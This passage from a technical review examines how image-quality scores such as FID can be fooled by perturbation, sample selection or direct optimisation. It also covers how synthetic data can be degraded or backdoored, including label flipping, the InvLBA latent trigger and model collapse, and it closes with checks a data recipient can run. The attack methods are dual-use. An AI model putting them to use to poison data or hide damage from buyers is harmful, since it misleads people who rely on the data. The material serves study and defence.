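Under the latent attack on StyleGAN2, R-FID rose by 43%, from 113.8 to 162.8, while FID rose twelvefold. R-FID's percentage increase was smaller partly because it started from a much higher value. The attack on R-FID also damaged the faces far more, which suggests that the robust features follow visible quality more closely. But without an attack, R-FID was still worse for the cleaner, less varied faces produced by truncation (119.9) than for the untruncated ones (113.8).

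*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) applies the same idea, adversarial training, to CLIP, a network that matches images with captions. The resulting measures of image similarity are harder to attack, but the networks classify clean images less accurately.

### Lowering FID without changing a pixel

An attacker can also improve FID by choosing which pictures to submit. In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) generated 250,000 pictures with StyleGAN2 and gave each a weight chosen to minimise FID. They then drew 50,000 pictures, using the weights as probabilities. FID fell from 5.30 to 1.78 for faces and from 12.96 to 3.59 for photographs of places, but the pictures did not look clearly better.

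The method works because Inception's features correspond closely to the 1,000 ImageNet classes, which do not include "person" or "face". For portraits, FID therefore responds strongly to objects like seat belts and bow ties, and selecting faces with the right share of these objects improves the score. When Kynkäänniemi and colleagues computed the distance with CLIP's features instead, it fell by only 4% for faces. KID, which Jin and Li reported alongside FID, was fooled as thoroughly because it normally uses the same Inception features.

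The scores can also be fooled by accident. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues compared StyleGAN2 with Projected FastGAN, whose discriminator uses a network pretrained on ImageNet. The two had similar FIDs, but Projected FastGAN's faces were more distorted. Its discriminator had probably trained the generator to reproduce ImageNet-like details that improve FID.

### Hiding mode collapse

Other attacks exploit the FID formula itself. FID is zero whenever two sets of features have the same mean and covariance, even if the sets are otherwise very different. For example, four points can match the mean and covariance of two uncorrelated features with mean zero and variances 3 and 1. The points (2, 0) and (−2, 0) each have probability 3/8, and (0, 2) and (0, −2) each have probability 1/8.

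Berthet, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MIND*, used this construction on 4,096 copies of a single picture. They made invisible changes to each copy to bring its features close to one of the required points. FID improved, falling to 11.2% of its starting value, although a person would still see complete mode collapse.

Their own score, MIND, projects the features onto many random directions and compares the full distributions along each one. It also fell, to 31.1% of its starting value. That attack was designed only to match the mean and covariance, so one designed against MIND might lower it further.

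In *What FID Hides*, Chen (2026) optimised 512 noise images together to match the mean and covariance of real ImageNet features. The noise got a better FID (24.7) than real pictures that were not in the reference set (58.6), though both numbers are high partly because the sets are so small. Chen's alternative, ZID, tests whether two sets of features differ in position or spread. It correctly rated the noise as much further from the reference than the real pictures, but the noise had been optimised only against FID.

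### Training a generator on its own score

Training a generator directly on FID was impractical until recently because a reliable score needs about 50,000 images, far more than fit in a training batch. Yang and colleagues solved this by keeping running averages of the features and calculating gradients only for the current batch of 1,024 images. Their one-step generators reached an FID of 0.72, below the 1.68 of real photographs. Yet human judges preferred real photographs to images from even their favorite generator, which was not the one with the lowest FID.

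In *AdvFD*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) showed how such training can go wrong. They froze a generator and learned one fixed pattern to add to every picture it produced. The pattern introduced visible artefacts but lowered FID from 3.31 to 2.56. When they trained another generator to reduce the Inception distance, it fell by 29.4% over 25,000 steps, while the distance in CLIP's features rose by 8.5%. Their remedy is to train the feature network along with the generator, so that it keeps detecting new differences, much as a GAN's discriminator does.

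### Do newer scores resist attack?

FID was still a standard tool in October 2026, according to *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (2026). The best-supported replacement computes the same distance with DINOv2, a network that learns from images without labels. In *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) asked more than 1,000 people to distinguish real images from images made by 41 generators. People found diffusion models the most convincing on three of the four datasets, but FID often ranked GANs higher. Switching to DINOv2 removed this disagreement. Some papers now report both scores, including *Improving Reconstruction of Representation Autoencoder* (2026).

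A score that agrees better with human judgment can still be fooled. Yang and colleagues trained a generator directly on the DINOv2 distance and cut that distance by 79%, but the generator's FID worsened from 3.31 to 4.89. Chen constructed artificial sets of features that fool the distance in DINO, an earlier version of the network, but did not turn them into images. An attack like Alfarra and colleagues' requires only the gradient of the network that supplies the features, so there is no strong reason to expect protection from switching to another network that was not adversarially trained.

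CLIP scores, which measure how well an image matches a text, can be fooled. *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP* (2024) found that noise and otherwise unedited photographs, changed by at most 2 out of 255 brightness levels, scored higher than images edited by a leading model.

A score that combines several networks is harder to fool. Yang and colleagues' score, FDr⁶, divides a generator's distance by that of real validation photographs in each of six feature spaces, then averages the results, so real photographs score 1. The generator with an FID of 0.72 scored 4.86, which showed a gap between its images and real photographs that its FID did not reflect. Training on three of the six networks lowered the score to 1.89, so an attacker who knows the networks can still optimise against them.

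### What this means for studies of poisoning and stability

In ordinary GAN training, the generator follows the discriminator's gradient and receives none from FID, so it has no direct way to find the perturbations in Alfarra and colleagues' attacks. Their results therefore do not overturn the experiments on poisoning and stability. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues consider large FIDs a fairly reliable sign of failed training, and find that when simple changes to settings improve FID, the images usually improve too. This makes the large jump in FID in the poisoned hospital experiment credible, especially since the images were visibly corrupted.

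Small differences in FID call for more caution. In tests by Kynkäänniemi and colleagues, matching only the most likely ImageNet class of each picture lowered FID by 8% to 11%, with little sign in CLIP's features that the pictures were better. Most of DAT's improvements, and the 9% gap between perturbed decoys and plain rubbish, are no larger than that. *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) notes that resizing and JPEG compression also affect FID and can even improve it after the pictures have got worse. FID is also doubtful for digits, X-rays and skin lesions, because they look so unlike the photographs on which Inception was trained.

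Researchers also optimize for the score to some extent when they choose the settings or the training checkpoint with the lowest FID. *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* (2026) cites an experiment in which tuning one setting for the lowest FID gave the worst individual pictures, as rated by a model of human preferences.

A dishonest supplier could submit selected or perturbed sample pictures, or train a corrupted generator on FID. They could also build a fixed pattern like Gao and colleagues' into the generator's last layer. None of these experiments combined a poisoned generator with an attack on the score, so it is unclear how much damage a supplier could hide. A buyer can make hiding it harder by generating the pictures independently, looking at them, and checking them with a feature network that the supplier did not know about in advance. These checks would still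 miss a backdoor like ReD, which leaves ordinary pictures almost unchanged, so the supplier would not need to fool the score.

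## What happens to synthetic data when its generator has been tampered with?

Many people rely on a generator's output without having access to the generator. For example, a hospital or bank that is not allowed to share its records can train a generator on them and release only the synthetic records. If someone has tampered with the real data or the generator, a classifier trained on the synthetic records may make more mistakes, overlook a small group or respond to a hidden trigger.

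In *Quality Degradation Attack in Synthetic Data*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe three parties involved in synthetic data. The data owner holds the real records. A provider, which may be an outside company or the owner itself, trains the generator and produces the synthetic records. The recipient, such as a research group or an open-data platform, uses or publishes them. Most earlier work on attacks against synthetic tables treated the recipient as the attacker, trying to recover private details. Here the attacker is the owner, the provider or an intruder in their systems.

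The rules that keep the real records private also make tampering hard to detect. Suppose 2.5% of a hospital's patients have a disease, and someone flips a tenth of the yes-or-no disease labels at random before training. The data would then show 12% of patients with the disease, though about four in five of those would be healthy. An ideal generator would reproduce these errors, and a recipient who doesn't know the true rate would have no reason to doubt the 12% figure.

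### A GAN for tables

The best-known GAN for tabular data is CTGAN, which Xu and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Modeling Tabular Data using Conditional GAN*. Tables often contain rare categories, and Xu and colleagues point out that a discriminator can hardly detect when one is missing. The value of the original GAN game depends on twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence (2·JSD) between the real and generated data. If a generator is perfect except that it never produces a category making up 1% of the data, 2·JSD rises from 0 to only about 0.007, out of a maximum of 1.39.

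CTGAN therefore trains on rare categories more often than they appear in the data. At each step, the software picks a categorical column at random, then picks one of its categories with a probability proportional to the logarithm of the category's count. The generator then produces a row in that category, and the critic is shown real rows from the same category. In a column with 9,900 "no" entries and 100 "yes" entries, the software picks "yes" a third of the time instead of 1%. After training, it can draw categories at their true frequencies.

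The usual way to judge the result is to train a classifier on synthetic rows and test it on real ones. Stoian, Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz (2025), in *A Survey on Deep Learning Approaches for Tabular Data Generation*, describe this as the most common test of whether synthetic tables are useful. Xu and colleagues scored the classifiers by F1, which is high only if a classifier finds most of the true cases and raises few false alarms:

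| Training data | Average F1 on real test data |
|---|---|
| Real rows | 0.743 |
| TVAE, a variational autoencoder for tables | 0.519 |
| CTGAN | 0.469 |
| Three earlier GANs | 0.137 to 0.162 |

Even without an attack, CTGAN's rows reduce the classifiers' F1 by more than a third. So a recipient whose classifier performs badly has no particular reason to suspect tampering. The test also needs real rows, which the recipient usually doesn't have.

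### Tampering before, during and after generation

Liu and colleagues tested attacks on three tables of 21,000 to 50,000 rows, known as Adult, Law and Loan. Their generators were CTGAN, TVAE and NFLOW, a normalising flow, which turns random numbers into data through reversible steps. The attacker does not know what the recipient will use the data for, and so simply tries to move the synthetic distribution as far as possible from the real one:

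$$\max\; \mathrm{dist}(p_{\text{synthetic}},\, p_{\text{real}}) \quad \text{subject to tampering with at most a share } r \text{ of the data}$$

Before generation, the attacker can flip labels, remove columns or substitute a table of random numbers. Column removal keeps only the columns that matter most for predicting the label. During generation, the attacker can stop training after 10 passes through the data instead of 100, or use an overly simple model. Afterwards, the attacker can double every number in the synthetic table or add heavy noise. The table gives the change in accuracy on real test data for three classifiers, and the change in the Wasserstein distance between synthetic and real data:

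| Attack | Logistic regression | Random forest | Neural network | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip 10% of labels | −1.32% | −4.69% | −2.87% | +388% |
| Flip 30% of labels | −2.05% | −9.38% | −4.34% | +284% |
| Flip 50% of labels | −43.18% | −41.04% | −44.03% | +295% |
| Keep 50% of columns | −24.62% | −21.51% | −23.04% | +430% |
| Keep 30% of columns | −2.04% | −6.38% | −2.77% | +650% |
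| Keep 10% of columns | −2.03% | −11.75% | −8.89% | +2,927% |
| Random numbers as source | −23.79% | −8.59% | −55.53% | +1,335% |
| Too little training | −1.12% | −1.59% | −1.61% | +100% |
| Overly simple model | −2.10% | −1.21% | −1.36% | +7% |
| Double the numbers | −18.17% | −1.17% | −1.64% | +856% |
| Add heavy noise | −41.33% | −0.82% | −2.17% | +1,079% |

The sudden drop at 50% flipped labels has little to do with the generators. Let η be the true probability of a "yes" for a person with given characteristics. After someone flips a share r of the labels at random, the probability of a recorded "yes" is

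$$r + (1-2r)\,\eta$$

For η = 0.9, the probability of a "yes" label is 0.82 at r = 0.1 and 0.66 at r = 0.3. "Yes" remains the better guess, so a classifier with enough data can still learn the right answer. At r = 0.5, the probability is 0.5 whatever the person's characteristics, so the labels contain no information for any generator or classifier to learn. A classifier that drops from 89% accuracy to 50% loses 44% of its accuracy, about what the neural network lost. The results for flipping 10% and 30% of the labels are more informative about realistic attacks, and there the losses were below 10%.

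The column-removal results are harder to explain. Liu and colleagues say the attack gets stronger as fewer columns remain, and the Wasserstein distance does increase as columns are removed. But all three classifiers lost the most accuracy when half the columns remained, which was the mildest version of the attack. In the label-flipping attack, the distance did not increase steadily as more labels were flipped. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a larger distance does not always mean a less useful table, although they define the attacker's objective as if it did.

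Every figure is an average over three generators and three tables, so the results don't show how CTGAN compares with the other two generators. Averages can also hide a few severe failures. If four of the nine combinations lost half their accuracy and the other five lost nothing, the average loss would be 22%, close to the losses with half the columns.

Accuracy may also be too lenient. The random forest's accuracy fell by only 8.59% even when the generator had learned from random numbers. One likely reason is that a classifier can score well by always choosing the most common label. If 2 in 1,000 card payments are fraudulent, a classifier that labels every payment legitimate is 99.8% accurate but catches no fraud. F1 would reveal this failure. When Xu and colleagues stopped CTGAN from training more often on rare categories, F1 on a credit-card table fell to zero.

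The two attacks during generation reduced each classifier's accuracy by only about 1% to 2%. Liu and colleagues note that such attacks are less destructive but harder to detect. They could also happen without malice, if a provider cuts training short to save money.

### A backdoor passed on through training images

An attacker who wants to control the recipient's classifier, rather than damage it generally, can hide a trigger in the synthetic data. Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, with images meant to enlarge small training sets. Their method, InvLBA, uses Stable Diffusion, which is a diffusion model, not a GAN.

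Stable Diffusion does its denoising on a compressed version of the picture, called a latent. InvLBA changes the latent u partway through:

$$u' = (1+w)\,u + b$$

The attacker first uses gradient descent to find values of w and b that make a substitute classifier assign pictures with this change to a chosen class. A limit on the size of the change keeps it invisible, and the remaining denoising steps help to hide it. The attacker then adds the change only to pictures that really belong to the chosen class, so all the labels are correct and checking them does not reveal the attack. After training on these pictures, the recipient's classifier tends to assign any picture with the same change to that class.

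Xiang and colleagues generated four pictures for every real one and planted the trigger in 20% of the chosen class's pictures. With ten equally common classes, that is about 2% of the whole training set. The success rate is the share of triggered test pictures that the classifier assigned to the chosen class:

| Training set | Success rate | Change in accuracy on clean pictures (percentage points) |
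|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, reduced | 98.27% | +0.27 |
| Celebrity faces, reduced | 97.56% | +0.44 |
| ImageNet, ten classes, reduced | 72.44% | −0.20 |
| Pets | 69.12% | −1.46 |
| Caltech-101 | 53.15% | +0.67 |
| Cars | 39.91% | +0.43 |

Twenty people who knew what triggers typically look like tried to pick the one poisoned picture out of five. They were wrong 80.2% of the time, about what guessing would give. Neural Cleanse, a standard test for backdoored classifiers, missed the backdoor on all three datasets tested. DataElixir, a purification method, lowered the backdoor's success rates by 16 to 21 percentage points but left all three above 50%. The backdoor also worked on classifiers whose architecture differed from the substitute's, with success rates between 50% and 98%.

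Older attacks that alter pixels did worse on generated images than on natural ones. Xiang and colleagues attribute this to generated images being harder to push out of their class, so the classifier has less reason to rely on the trigger. Their measurements only partly support this explanation. On the ImageNet subset, a clean classifier's confidence in the true class was 0.33 for natural images with a pixel trigger. For generated images, it was 0.45 with a pixel trigger and 0.38 with InvLBA. By that measure, natural images should have been the easiest to exploit, yet the best older attack succeeded on them only 40.89% of the time. The design of the latent trigger must therefore also matter for some other reason.

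A GAN generator also has intermediate values that an attacker could change in the same way, but Xiang and colleagues did not test one.

### Decay without an attacker

Synthetic data can also degrade without tampering, when generators learn from the output of earlier generators. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) trained StyleGAN2 on 70,000 photographs of faces at 128 × 128 pixels. They trained a new StyleGAN2 from scratch on 70,000 generated faces, another on the output of that one, and so on. A faint cross-hatched pattern in the early faces grew stronger with each generation. FID worsened, and the faces became less realistic and less varied.

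A bell curve is enough to show why variety disappears. Suppose each generation estimates a variance from n random draws and passes on n new draws from the estimated curve. The estimate is correct on average, but the errors multiply. A variance that rises by half and then falls by half ends at 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 of its original value. On average, the logarithm of the variance changes in each generation by

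$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{\sigma_{t+1}^2}{\sigma_t^2}\right] \approx -\frac{1}{n-1}$$

With 100 draws, the typical variance falls by about 1% per generation, leaving about 37% of the original variance after 100 generations. Alemohammad and colleagues prove that the variance eventually reaches zero for any fixed number of draws.

Choosing only the best-looking output speeds up the loss of variety. If each generation samples with 70% of the estimated variance, less than 17% of the original variance remains after five generations. When Alemohammad and colleagues used truncated sampling with StyleGAN2, the faces stayed realistic but lost variety faster.

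Keeping the original photographs in the training set slowed the decline but did not stop it. Each StyleGAN2 trained on all 70,000 real faces plus 70,000 synthetic faces from each earlier generator, so the real share fell from a half in the second generation to a sixth in the sixth. The shrinking share cannot fully explain the decline, because a diffusion model of handwritten digits also got worse when half of its training data was real in every generation. Adding fresh real data in each generation prevented continuing decay, but Alemohammad and colleagues showed this only for bell curves and a diffusion model of digits.

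Later papers agree that real data help but disagree on how much is enough. *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training* (2024) cites a finding that repeated fine-tuning need not lead to collapse if the synthetic share is low enough. According to *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024), keeping the output of all earlier generations reduces the decay, while fresh real data or an outside check on the synthetic data can prevent it. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) lists conflicting results, from serious harm caused by a small synthetic share to cases where synthetic data improved the model. The survey *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) also lists a sufficiently high share of real data as a safeguard.

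Tabular data can also degrade when it is regenerated repeatedly. In *Stable and Privacy-Preserving Synthetic Educational Data with Empirical Marginals*, Diaz Ramos, Luzi and colleagues (2026) regenerated a census table three times with TVAE, and the values in its capital-gains column became more concentrated each time. In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025), producing a larger synthetic table in each round prevented collapse, but the generator was a simple statistical model.

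None of this decay requires an attacker, but the same loop can magnify an attack. Suppose that in each round a share p of the training data is fresh and clean, a share a comes from an attacker, and the rest is the previous generator's output. If every generator reproduces its training data perfectly, the poisoned share s of the output settles where

$$s = a + (1-p-a)\,s, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = \frac{a}{p+a}$$

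If each round's training data is 9% fresh clean data, 1% poison and 90% output from the previous generator, a tenth of the output eventually becomes poisoned. If the attacker stops, the poison fades as clean data replace it. Without fresh data, even perfect generators would pass on a single poisoning indefinitely.

### Small groups that go missing

A generator can also underrepresent small groups after a single round of training, because mode collapse tends to remove what is already rare. Jain, Olmo and colleagues (2020), in *Imperfect ImaGANation*, measured this on 17,245 portraits of engineering professors at American universities. They trained a DCGAN and ProGAN, a more advanced design, and asked people to classify real and generated faces:

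| Faces | Feminine features | Non-white |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 20% | 24% |
| DCGAN | 6.67% | 1.33% |
| ProGAN | no collapse found | 11.33% |

Of 10,000 faces generated by this DCGAN, about 130 would be non-white, compared with 2,400 in a set that matched the real data. The percentages are rough because they come from 150 generated faces per GAN and apparently only 50 real ones. The drop for DCGAN is still far too large to be chance, but the evidence for ProGAN is weaker. *Imagining an Engineer* (2018), an earlier version of the experiment, found a similar pattern, with feminine faces falling from 16.67% to 5.08%.

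A skewed mix does not reveal whether poor training or a backdoor caused it.

Counting the samples in each category may not reveal the damage. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, repeatedly retrained a generator on a mixture of fresh clothing pictures and its own output, with noise added to some of the output. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the pictures as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. The noise had pushed other items into the bag category and made the actual bags less typical. Their generator was a flow-matching model, which is closer to a diffusion model than to a GAN.

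### What a recipient can check

Stoian and colleagues describe checks that need no real data because they test synthetic records against known facts, such as that a patient's lowest haemoglobin reading cannot exceed the highest. Such rules would catch crude tampering like doubling every number, which turns a 70-year-old into a 140-year-old. They would miss flipped labels, because each altered row is still possible.

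Provenance records can fill part of that gap. Liu and colleagues recommend tracking where the data came from and auditing the generator's settings. A log of the training run would show if the provider stopped after 10 passes instead of 100. If the owner publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the real table before handing it over, an auditor with access can check that the provider trained on the same table. A fingerprint of the synthetic file would expose later changes to it. But neither fingerprint would reveal that the owner had altered the real records before fingerprinting them.

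The most direct test of synthetic data's usefulness is to run the recipient's classifier on real records. The owner sets these records aside before training and gives them to a trusted third party, which runs the test and returns only the scores. The third party should also report the score of a classifier trained on real data, since classifiers trained on synthetic data score well below that even when the CTGAN hasn't been tampered with. A loss of 2.87%, as with 10% flipped labels, could easily go unnoticed within this normal gap. The test also fails if the person who tampered with the training data chose the test records. An FID reported by the provider is no substitute, because the provider can manipulate it.

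The classifier should be scored separately for each group that matters, which requires a large test set. In a set of 10,000 records, a 1% group has only 100 members. If the classifier is right about 70 of them, its true accuracy for that group could plausibly be between 61% and 79%. The recipient can also compare each group's share of the synthetic data with counts from the owner. *A Systematic Study on Quantifying Bias in GAN-Augmented Data* (Liu, 2023) found that no single automatic measure reliably shows how much a GAN has worsened bias across different kinds of images, so direct counts are safer than one summary score.

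A clean test set will not reveal a backdoor like InvLBA's, because the classifier remains just as accurate on ordinary images. A recipient who is allowed to hold the original images can generate the synthetic images in-house, using a model file that matches the developer's published version. Otherwise, the recipient has to rely on the supplier's records of how it made the images.
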